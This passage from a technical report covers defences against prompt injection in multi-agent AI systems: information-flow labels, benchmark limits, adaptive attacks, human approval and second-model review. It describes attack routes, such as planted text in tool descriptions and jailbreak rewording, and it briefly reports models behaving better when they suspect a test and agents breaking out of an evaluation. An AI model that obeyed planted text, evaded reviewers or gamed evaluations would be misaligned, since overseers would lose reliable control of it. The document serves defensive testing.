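- **Trusted action:** an agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and the inputs to it, depend on trusted data alone.
- **Permitted flow:** an agent may send data only if every recipient may read it.

If the company applies the permitted-flow rule to every email and the trusted-action rule to every consequential action, the results are:

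| Proposed action | With the two documents | After the web page |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a colleague's department | Allowed | Allowed |
| Correct an entry in the staff directory | Allowed | Blocked |
| Email the summary to Ben | Allowed | Blocked if the company treats email as consequential |
| Email the summary to Dev | Blocked | Blocked |

Some systems are more lenient. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that allows a message if it satisfies either rule. Ben's original message to Dev would pass because no untrusted data had influenced it, and the system treats the sharing as intentional. This approach stops an outsider from stealing data but doesn't prevent an accidental disclosure, which is one of the company's two failures.

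The permitted-flow rule alone wouldn't prevent the false alarm. If all staff may read a customer's complaint, they may also read an alarm based on it. The company therefore needs the permitted-flow rule for every message and the trusted-action rule at least for mass emails.

The permitted-flow rule would also stop OMNI-LEAK. The social security numbers would carry a label listing only cleared staff, so the platform would refuse to send them to the attacker's address, however the planted text was worded. This works only if the label stays with the numbers from the database to the email service.

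### How FIDES applies labels to an agent

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built these rules into a system called FIDES. It keeps a running label for everything the planner, the model that chooses the next step, has read. A task proceeds as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field.
2. If a field's label is stricter than the planner's running label, FIDES stores the field as a variable and shows the planner only its name.
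3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it and accept the stricter label.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the policy.

FIDES hides less from the planner than the Dual LLM pattern does, because the planner can read any field that wouldn't tighten its label. Unlike a CaMeL agent, the planner can choose its next step after each result. As in Trident, it can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, and the policy may let the planner act on the answer because the answer carries so little untrusted information.

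The original tests used AgentDojo and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and are now mainly of historical interest. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with the same checks also carried out none, so the checks made the system secure, not the hiding of data. FIDES hides data so that the agent can complete more tasks under the checks.

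| Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four areas, the checks lowered the ordinary agent's score by about 42 percentage points, and FIDES recovered about 8 of them. It did better with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that handled variables more reliably.

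The perfect security result is partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. FIDES guarantees protection only against direct data flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about the data that influenced those calls.

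### Why labels become too strict

A model reads all its inputs together, and any of them could affect any word of its output. Nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs did, so the safe choice is to give the output the restrictions of all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the result as label explosion, in which nearly everything ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

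The company would soon have this problem. Its agents use Ben's permissions, so he is allowed to read everything they open and always stays in the set of readers. But after the agents open a few more documents, he may be the only reader left, and the notification agent could then email nobody else. After reading one customer complaint, the agents could take no consequential action for the rest of the session.

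*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more data can't reverse this. Each new label is the old one combined with the label of whatever the agent has just read, so it can only stay the same or become stricter. An agent that responds to a blocked email by looking for more information may therefore end up more restricted.

Integrity labels can lower task completion especially sharply. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a system that writes a complete plan and checks its labels before running any tool. With the label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of AgentDojo runs and 0.2% of runs in a version where each test contained several related requests. But the agents completed far fewer tasks with the checks on: 29.0% on AgentDojo, compared with 53.0% when the checks were off, and 35.3% on the other version, compared with 62.5%. The main reason is that many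 legitimate tasks use outside data in an important action. Paying an invoice, for example, requires an account number that the supplier wrote.

### Reading restricted data in a separate branch

One remedy is to keep restricted data away from the agent that has to act later. FIDES does this by storing the data in variables. Another option is to have a sub-agent read the data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the sub-agent returns a labelled result that the outer agent can't read without tightening its own label. This sub-agent can use tools, unlike the quarantined model in the Dual LLM pattern, because its label limits what it may do after reading untrusted text.

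APPA, a system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, lets an agent start a temporary branch for one piece of reading. The branch starts with its parent's label. As the branch reads, its own label tightens, but the parent's stays the same. Before the branch starts, the parent fixes the form of the answer, such as yes or no, a number within a range, or a choice from a list. If the operator has chosen to trust answers in that form, the parent can use the answer without changing its own label.

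At the company, a branch could read a complaint and return only "urgent" or "not urgent". Instructions hidden in the complaint could still steer the branch's answer, so the operator should trust such answers only where a wrong one would do little harm. Discarding the branch also doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

In simulated company workflows, APPA completed 88–90% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% when the researchers removed the branches. It fell to 35% when they instead removed the suggestions that APPA gives an agent after blocking an action.

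Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two setups based on FIDES, and attacks succeeded in 26–35% of the runs for each model and prompt setting. The policies in those setups left out some of the rules that the workflows tested, such as limits on exact recipients, so these results don't show that FIDES itself is weak.

### Planning around the restrictions

FIDES doesn't give its planner information about which actions the policy will block, so the planner may open a variable it could have left closed. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and the policy for each tool. Before opening untrusted data, the planner must give a reason and list the tool calls it expects to make next.

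They counted how many AgentDojo tasks each design could finish without asking a person to approve anything. With o3-mini, a 2025 model, the results were:

| Design | Tasks completed without approval (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals in total for the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). A bad plan adds approvals or leaves a task unfinished, but it doesn't weaken security, because separate software enforces the policy.

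The company's orchestrator could plan this way by having the database agent look up a department in the staff directory before the complaints are opened. Planning can't help when a task, such as deciding how to answer a complaint, depends on the restricted data.

### Controlled exceptions

An exception can relax either label. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, and declassification lets more people read confidential data.

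Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten items after asking once instead of ten times. But the endorsement would also cover an eleventh item that an attacker had added, so the user needs to read the whole email before endorsing it.

Prudentia offers endorsement but not declassification. Kolluri and colleagues prefer approval of a single action to relabelling the data for every later use, because whether it is right to release private information depends heavily on the situation. Similarly, each APPA approval covers one exact tool call and leaves the labels unchanged. If an authorised person approved sending Ben's summary to Dev, a second message with the same content would need a new approval.

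The lenient policy that requires only one of the two rules to be met is a standing exception called robust declassification. It lets confidential data out whenever no untrusted data has influenced the decision. This is convenient, but nobody reviews the individual releases.

Shim and colleagues automated part of the decision in FlowSeal, their defence against the privacy attacks described earlier. FlowSeal labels each record with its owner, based on where the record came from. Software outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share data. When necessary, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records to determine whether it reveals them. That model doesn't receive the agent's conversation, so an attacker can't manipulate it that way.

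In the test where an outsider invited the agent to fill in a shared document, FlowSeal cut leakage from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. The separate model could still miss a well-disguised disclosure, and the tests didn't include prompt injection.

### Finer labels and Flowsh

Labels restrict less when they cover smaller pieces of data. If each field in a database row has its own label, an agent can use a trusted date without becoming subject to the restrictions on an untrusted comment in the same row.

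Knowing which inputs a model used would help even more. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from only those messages. The new response can carry a looser label because the model no longer receives the other messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests going further by measuring how much an output reveals about each input, removing inputs to see how the agent's actions change, or tracing the information inside the model. It presents all three as open research.

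*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to the shell, a program that runs typed commands and gives agents access to files, networks and other software. Because it is hard to tell from a command's text what it will read or change, a cautious system has to treat the command as though it might have read anything.

Flowsh instead runs the command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which sites it contacts, and combines the labels of only those files and sites. It checks file changes before applying them and network requests before sending them. Labels stay attached to saved files, so a later session that opens a file inherits its restrictions.

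Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks, running each three times. They compared it with a sandbox that allowed every operation and with a simpler system that labelled the agent's context but made worst-case assumptions about every command. In the first two rows below, a simulated approver answered every request without error. In the last two rows, nobody could approve requests.

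| Setup | Office tasks completed (%) | Approvals per completed office task | Command-line tasks completed (%) | Approvals per completed command-line task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox with approvals | 96.1 | 6.7 | 77.5 | 9.7 |
| Flowsh with approvals | 88.2 | 1.2 | 67.8 | 0.4 |
| Flowsh without approvals | 58.8 | None | 61.8 | None |
| Simpler labels without approvals | 35.3 | None | 21.3 | None |

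Flowsh therefore needed 5.8 times fewer approvals for office tasks and 22.5 times fewer for command-line tasks. However, its task completion rate was 8–10 percentage points lower, and tasks took 17–34% longer.

In the security test, the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote once planted text reached it. None of the 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh without approvals, and this result doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist injection. However, Flowsh used the lenient policy that accepts either rule, so the result doesn't cover accidental disclosures from sessions with only trusted data.

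Without approvals, Flowsh completed every run of the office tasks that used only trusted data, but 22.2% of runs that combined untrusted and confidential data. The company's agents would often face that combination, for instance when they answer a complaint using a customer's records. Flowsh's labels are also coarse in places. One label covers everything from a website, even if thousands of people write there, and one label covers all the files that a command changes.

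### What must hold when agents hand over data

The company's labels have to survive two hand-overs, from the database agent to the orchestrator and from the orchestrator to the notification agent. For that, four conditions need to hold:

1. **Software carries the label alongside the text.** A model might leave out a label written in the message, or an attacker might forge one.
2. **The receiving agent starts with the restrictions on what it receives.** Kravchenko and colleagues warn that starting a branch with a clean label would let it release confidential data that its parent had already read.
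3. **Both agents' software interprets the label in the same way.** Zhou and Zhang point out that a limit on recipients must continue to bind delegated agents and the tools they use to release information. "Ben" must therefore mean the same person to both agents.
4. **Saved data keeps its label, and the platform updates the label when access changes.** Otherwise, someone who has lost access to a record could still read an old summary of it.

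In tests, Flowsh kept labels on files between sessions, and SPA kept them on stored results between requests. SPA's label checks interfered only slightly with reuse. Later requests retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of cases with the checks on and 95.4% with them off. But Flowsh and SPA each had one main agent, and APPA's branches were temporary copies of a single agent. Multi-CaMeL is designed to pass labels between separate agents, but Peters-Gill and colleagues did not test that part.

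*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name on groups of agents. The system attaches labels such as "sensitive read" and "external send" to a request, copies them to every message and delegated task that follows, and blocks a risky action at the end of a forbidden path. Average attack success across four benchmarks fell from 69.3% to 12.7%, and the agents still completed 89–92% of harmless tasks.

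The remaining attacks show the drawback of having a model assign some of the labels, since the fixed rules can't act on a risk that the model misses. When the researchers reworded the harmful requests using a known jailbreak method, attack success rose to 32.3%. SafeFlow's labels also describe kinds of risk rather than list permitted readers, so they can't specify that a summary may go to Ben but not to Dev.

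None of these studies tested reader lists passed between agents with separate permissions while the confidentiality rules were on. Until someone does, the company would be safer extending its rule for sessions that have queried a restricted table. The platform would store one label for the whole session outside all three agents and tighten it after every database query. The email service would check that label before sending each message, so no agent would have to pass it on. Like the narrower rule, this would block some harmless emails.

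## Testing whether the defences hold

Published results can help the company choose its defences, but nobody has tested its particular mix of models, permissions and hand-overs. The company therefore has to attack its own system, preferably using a copy with invented records and no way to send real email.

### What to measure

A defence can stop every attack by preventing the agent from completing any task. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that when Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on their AgentDyn tasks, no attack succeeded with any model, but the agents also failed every ordinary task.

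A test should therefore also count how often the system completes ordinary tasks, both with and without planted text in what it reads. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrained a small Llama model on recorded attacks using two methods. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 15% of test tasks against the first version and 25% against the second. However, the first version completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, compared with 30% for the second and 40% for the original model.

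The company also needs to know whether the model or the platform stopped each failed attack. Suppose the model requests the harmful action in a share *m* of attacks, and the platform lets through a share *q* of those requests. Then

attack success rate = *m* × *q*.

An attack success rate of 2% could mean that the model requests the attacker's intended action in 2% of attacks and the platform blocks none of those requests. It could also mean that the model requests the action in 50% of attacks and the platform allows 4% of those requests. The first system depends entirely on the model's resistance. To distinguish the two cases, the company has to log every requested action and the platform's decision.

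Testers can also run the same attacks with the platform's checks off and then on. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), which used attacker goals from AgentDojo, turning the checks on cut attack success from 47.3% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and a Claude Haiku model. For Grok-4, the rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, although it was 0.9% on the paper's own tasks with the checks on. The paper attributes the higher AgentDojo rate to Grok-4's hedged critiques, because clear safety verdicts were harder to get on those more open-ended tasks. A check that depends on a model's verdict can therefore fail when the model doesn't give a clear one.

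### AgentDojo and its limits

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that researchers have used to test CaMeL, FIDES and many other defences. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants an attack in something the agent has to read during the task, such as an email or a file.

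The first version had 27 attacker goals and 629 test cases. Version 1.2.1 has 35 goals and pairs every user task with every goal in the same setting, which gives the 949 cases that *SecOPD* (2026) lists:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

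Ordinary code scores each case by checking what changed, such as whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too. A model judge and a rule-based check can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. In *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, a model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while a rule-based check gave 15.4%.

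*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives agents the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, to test whether they can achieve them. Without this control, an agent too weak to finish the attack would look secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, possibly because the weaker ones could not finish the attacks.

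The benchmark is now old enough to be saturated, meaning that undefended models score almost perfectly and it can't distinguish a good defence from a useless one. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a UK government version, reports that by June 2025 the standard public attack worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 8.5% of cases without any added defence. In MultiAgentDojo, the multi-agent version, no attack worked on an undefended GPT-5.5. The US and UK AI safety institutes have developed stronger attacks for AgentDojo but haven't released them.

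Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable either. The same type of attack succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time on the original leaderboard and 31.4% of the time in the UK version. The task set had changed between the two tests, which may explain much of the difference.

AgentDojo's tasks also involve only a single agent and are short, averaging about three steps by Li and colleagues' count. Its scoring can overstate how well a defence works. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required details. An agent that pays the attacker the wrong amount could therefore count as having resisted.

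Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so current models could have learned about it in training. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This correlation does not show that suspecting a test made the model act more safely. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents recognised ExploitGym, a well-known public test, during the incident in which they broke out of an evaluation.

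Neither study used AgentDojo, but suspicion that it was being tested may also explain Claude Fable 5's many refusals in MultiAgentDojo. The company can reduce this problem by writing private test cases that resemble its staff's real requests.

### Testing every way in

Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents an adaptive method from a study of 14 models. The method isolates variables by changing one part of a test and keeping the rest the same, so that a difference in the results has only one likely cause.

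In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack's success depends on where it enters. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed identical text in either a tool's output or its description. Against Gemini 3 Flash, 8.8% of attacks succeeded through the output and 74.6% through the description. Against GPT-4.1, 54.9% succeeded through the output and 6.8% through the description.

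Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the attack moved from tool outputs to descriptions. About half would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so testing tool outputs barely predicted which model would do better on descriptions. However, testing outputs alone underestimated the worse of a model's two rates by a median of only 1.4 percentage points, so it did not miss a serious weakness in most models.

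How well the defences worked also depended on the entry point. Spotlighting and repeating the user's request worked well against attacks in tool outputs but left much more risk from attacks in tool descriptions. The company should therefore run attacks through every source of untrusted content on its map, including the descriptions of any tools supplied by outsiders.

### How to read an attack success rate

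Suppose a defence stops all 949 AgentDojo attacks. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *p*)⁹⁴⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.4%.

Even when every attack in a test fails, the true attack success rate may be above zero, and smaller tests leave a higher upper bound on it. *DefenseComposer* (2026) points out that with no successes in 40 runs, the upper bound is 8.8%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, which still leaves an upper bound of 2.8%.

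Even an upper bound of 0.4% is optimistic for AgentDojo, because its 949 cases reuse the same tasks and goals. If the result depended only on the attacker's goal, there would be only 35 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 10%. Neither bound covers types of attack that the test left out.

The next thing to check is how many attempts the rate assumes. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

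1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Attempts are seldom independent in practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken, so the formula's predictions can be compared with actual results. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The last column below shows how many scenarios the formula predicts would be broken.

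| Model, with thinking on | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with injection detectors | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Opus 5 with injection detectors | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |

The attacker broke fewer scenarios than predicted in every row because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If scenario *i* has a success rate of *pᵢ* per attempt, the expected share broken after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ. Putting the average rate into the formula instead gives an equal or higher share. For example, if half the scenarios have a rate of 1% and the rest can't be broken, the average rate is 0.5%, but 200 attempts would break about 43% of scenarios, not the 63% calculated from that average.

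An older result shows the same flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker, for instance when the attacker learns from each refusal. An email that works on one employee's agent will probably work on many others, so the company can't treat a hundred inboxes as a hundred independent chances. But repeated attempts also give the company more opportunities to notice the attack.

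The choice of measure changes how good a defence looks. For Opus 5, the detectors cut successful attempts by 85% but broken scenarios by only 59%. The second figure is more relevant to a company facing an attacker who can keep trying. *Render Before Reading* counts a case as broken if any of seven attack templates works, so its rates aren't comparable with rates per attempt, even though both are called "attack success rate".

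### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks measures its resistance to what the *AutoPI* (2026) paper calls "a frozen distribution". Developers can fit a defence to those attacks, sometimes unintentionally, but a real attacker can write different ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat defences that had reported attack success rates near zero.

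Anthropic's system card contains a newer example. On a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Opus 5. In the coding test with the automated attacker, Fable 5.1 did worse, at 9.26% compared with 2.68% for Opus 5. The two tests use different scenarios, so the attacker's methods may not explain the whole reversal. But a company that used only the fixed benchmark to choose a model for coding agents could easily end up with the more vulnerable one.

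An attack can be "adaptive" in two senses, which He, Wang and colleagues distinguish. The attacker may know which defence is in place, or may revise the attack after seeing how the agent responds. A strong test includes both, and its report should state what the testers knew, what feedback they received and how many attempts they had.

The automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test was only partly adaptive. Its developer, Gray Swan, trained it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. It therefore knew the scenarios better than a real attacker would, but couldn't adjust to the new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that this attacker is unreliable for comparing different developers' models because it was trained against Claude models.

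Anyone who tunes a defence on known attacks should keep some attacks back for the final test. *CounterSteer* (2026) keeps back whole families of attack templates as well as individual examples, since a reworded attack is hardly new. It also reports attacks that trigger a new tool call separately from attacks that change the details of a legitimate call. The company should report them separately too, because a fixed plan can stop the first kind and still permit the second.

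A larger collection of attacks isn't necessarily more varied. In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded on 33.39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

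He, Wang and colleagues suspect that both tools kept rewording a few tricks. Each tool had some incentive to vary its attacks, but RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When the researchers sorted the attacks by underlying strategy, they found that neither collection added much that was new after the early stages of training. They rewarded their own tool for successful attacks that used a new strategy, and its collection explained far more of a separate set of attacks than the other two did.

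The evidence that the larger collection made agents weaker is thin. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already broke them. PISmith's data gave the worse result in three of four comparisons, but the other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks. There is a stronger case for the practical advice that a vendor advertising thousands of successful test attacks should be able to say how many different strategies they represent.

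### A six-agent study with four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a system much more like the company's than AgentDojo is. An orchestrator directed five agents that retrieved financial documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers tried 50 attacks through each of 14 routes and counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

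The researchers tried four defences: a digital signature and record of origin on each message; a filter on everything that entered or left an agent; a limit on each agent to the tools for its role; and a monitor for unusual patterns of messages. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool outputs (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator's coordination (3) |
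|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signed messages | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Filter at each agent | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Tools limited by role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Monitor | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% matches the average over the 14 routes, but the rates in the last row average only 3.2%. Some of the defended rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of attacks. For example, 1.2% of 200 attacks (50 on each of four routes) would be 2.4 successes. Paul and Nandy may have pooled or repeated runs, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

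How they chose the attacks matters more. They revised failed attacks until the attacks got past the agents' instructions, then ran the same fixed set against the four defences. The attacks were therefore adapted only to the undefended system. That probably explains part of the fall from 31.2%, and an attacker who adapted to the defences would very likely do better than 4.2%. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may succeed more often.

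The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and each route's figure is the highest of the three models' rates. The highest rates could come from different models on different routes, so the 31.2% may not describe any actual system. Chance variation also raises the highest rate. If all three models had a true rate of 30%, the highest of three 50-attack tests would average about 35%.

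A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an honest agent can sign a summary that contains planted text, as happens in boundary laundering. The fall to 2.8% therefore probably depends on how the test attacks reached the receiving agent. The filter did worse than expected. It checked every message between agents, yet attacks through those messages still succeeded 31% of the time.

Paul and Nandy didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the defended system completed. They report that the filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content and that a typical workflow has 15 messages between agents. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 30% of workflows would have at least one harmless message flagged (1 − 0.977¹⁵). That could seriously disrupt ordinary work, depending on what happens to flagged messages.

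The study gives the company a useful list of routes to test and some evidence that one defence won't cover them all, but it doesn't give a failure rate the company can expect. The most transferable result is for limiting tools by role, because an outside gateway enforces the limit and even a fully hijacked agent can't call a tool beyond it. However, this defence reduced the overall rates comparatively little, since many attacks misuse tools the agent is supposed to have.

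### Tests for the joints between agents

An attack on the whole system may fail for reasons unrelated to the platform. Suppose the company runs 500 attacks, the model requests a forbidden email in five of them, and the platform blocks all five. The platform has been tested only five times, so the upper bound on the share of such requests it lets through is 52%.

The company can avoid this by assuming the attack has already worked. A tester replaces one agent's model with a script that requests forbidden actions directly, much as Dantuluri and Sundi did with LangGraph. The tester doesn't need to plant any text, and the script can make as many requests as the tester wants.

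| Question | What the tester does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does a limit survive the hand-over? | Starts a task limited to reading the staff directory, and has a scripted database agent request the salary table and then a change to the directory | The database refuses both requests, although the user could make them directly |
| Does a label survive the hand-over? | Puts an invented salary in the restricted table, has the agents summarise it, and has the notification agent send the summary to an uncleared colleague | The email service refuses, even if the summary doesn't quote the salary |
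| Does the platform contain a hijacked agent? | Replaces each agent in turn with a script that requests every action on the company's map, with false claims that the user approved it | The platform refuses everything outside that agent's limits for the task |

Each test needs variations. To test limits, the script can present an expired token, a token from another session, or a task that has passed through a second sub-agent. To test labels, the tester can save the summary in one session, remove someone's access, and load the summary in that person's next session. The tester should also have a hijacked orchestrator try to edit another agent's settings and start a sub-agent without the usual checks.

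Each test for a refusal also needs a matching request that the platform should allow, such as sending the same salary summary to a cleared manager. Otherwise, a broken email service that sends nothing would pass every test.

When fixed code makes the decision, repeating an identical request hundreds of times adds little, because the answer should be the same each time. Testing more actions and routes is more useful. When a model assigns a label or approves an action, the company needs repeated trials, adaptive attacks and confidence intervals. It should rerun both kinds of test whenever it changes a model, a tool or a permission.

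The tester should also record the harm a hijacked agent can do within its limits. The notification agent, for instance, may still be able to send a false message to the manager's own team. A script based on the company's map will miss any route the map leaves out. Someone who didn't draw the map should therefore compare it with the logs to find any hand-overs it doesn't show.

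## Approving actions, withdrawing access and handling breaches

An email that passes every rule can still contain a lie planted by an attacker. The company can have a person approve such emails, but this helps only if that person reads them carefully. The company also needs a way to stop running agents and to work out afterwards what they did.

### Choosing which actions need approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA and its partners released in May, recommends classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action, because a hijacked agent could decide that nothing needs approval.

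Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the system's design. The company can undo a change to the staff directory if the database keeps the old entry. Nobody can reliably recall an email once it is sent, but if the platform holds it for ten minutes first, someone can cancel it during that time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Australian government published in August 2026, recommends similar delays for deals between organisations.

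The company should also consider whether the session has read untrusted content. If it hasn't, a bad action is probably a mistake. If it has, the action could be an attack, and the person approving it should be able to read the outsider's text. The company might set these rules:

| Proposed action | Session has read only trusted text | Session has read an outsider's text |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a department | No approval | No approval |
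| Correct a directory entry, keeping the old one | No approval | Approval |
| Email the manager's team | No approval | Approval |
| Email all staff | Approval by the communications office | Approval by the communications office, then a delay |
| Send a restricted record to uncleared staff | Blocked unless someone with authority over the record releases it | Blocked |

Many sessions will fall into the last column because customers and junior employees can write to the open tables. The company could therefore ask for approval far too often.

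### How people respond to frequent requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command. Users also start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, which avoids the requests altogether.

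Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. During each session, a research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

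The testers caught only six commands that the reviewer missed, so adding the human check would have made almost no difference. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. But the testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. The study is good evidence against asking people to approve everything, but it doesn't show how well a trained person would judge one unusual request a week.

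*Risks and Controls* recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed that limit, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The company should also put known bad requests into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers need the power to stop an agent or undo its work, since approving or refusing single actions may not be enough.

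The platform should generate the approval request and show the email's exact text and recipients. If the agent writes the description, an attacker who controls the agent can make a harmful email look routine.

### Review by a second model

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests with review by a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without this review. The second model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and starting a sub-agent. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about any action it flagged.

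In Claude Code, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This means planted text can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent can't argue for an action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test | Error rate |
|---|---|
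| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, early version | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, early version | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, early version | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

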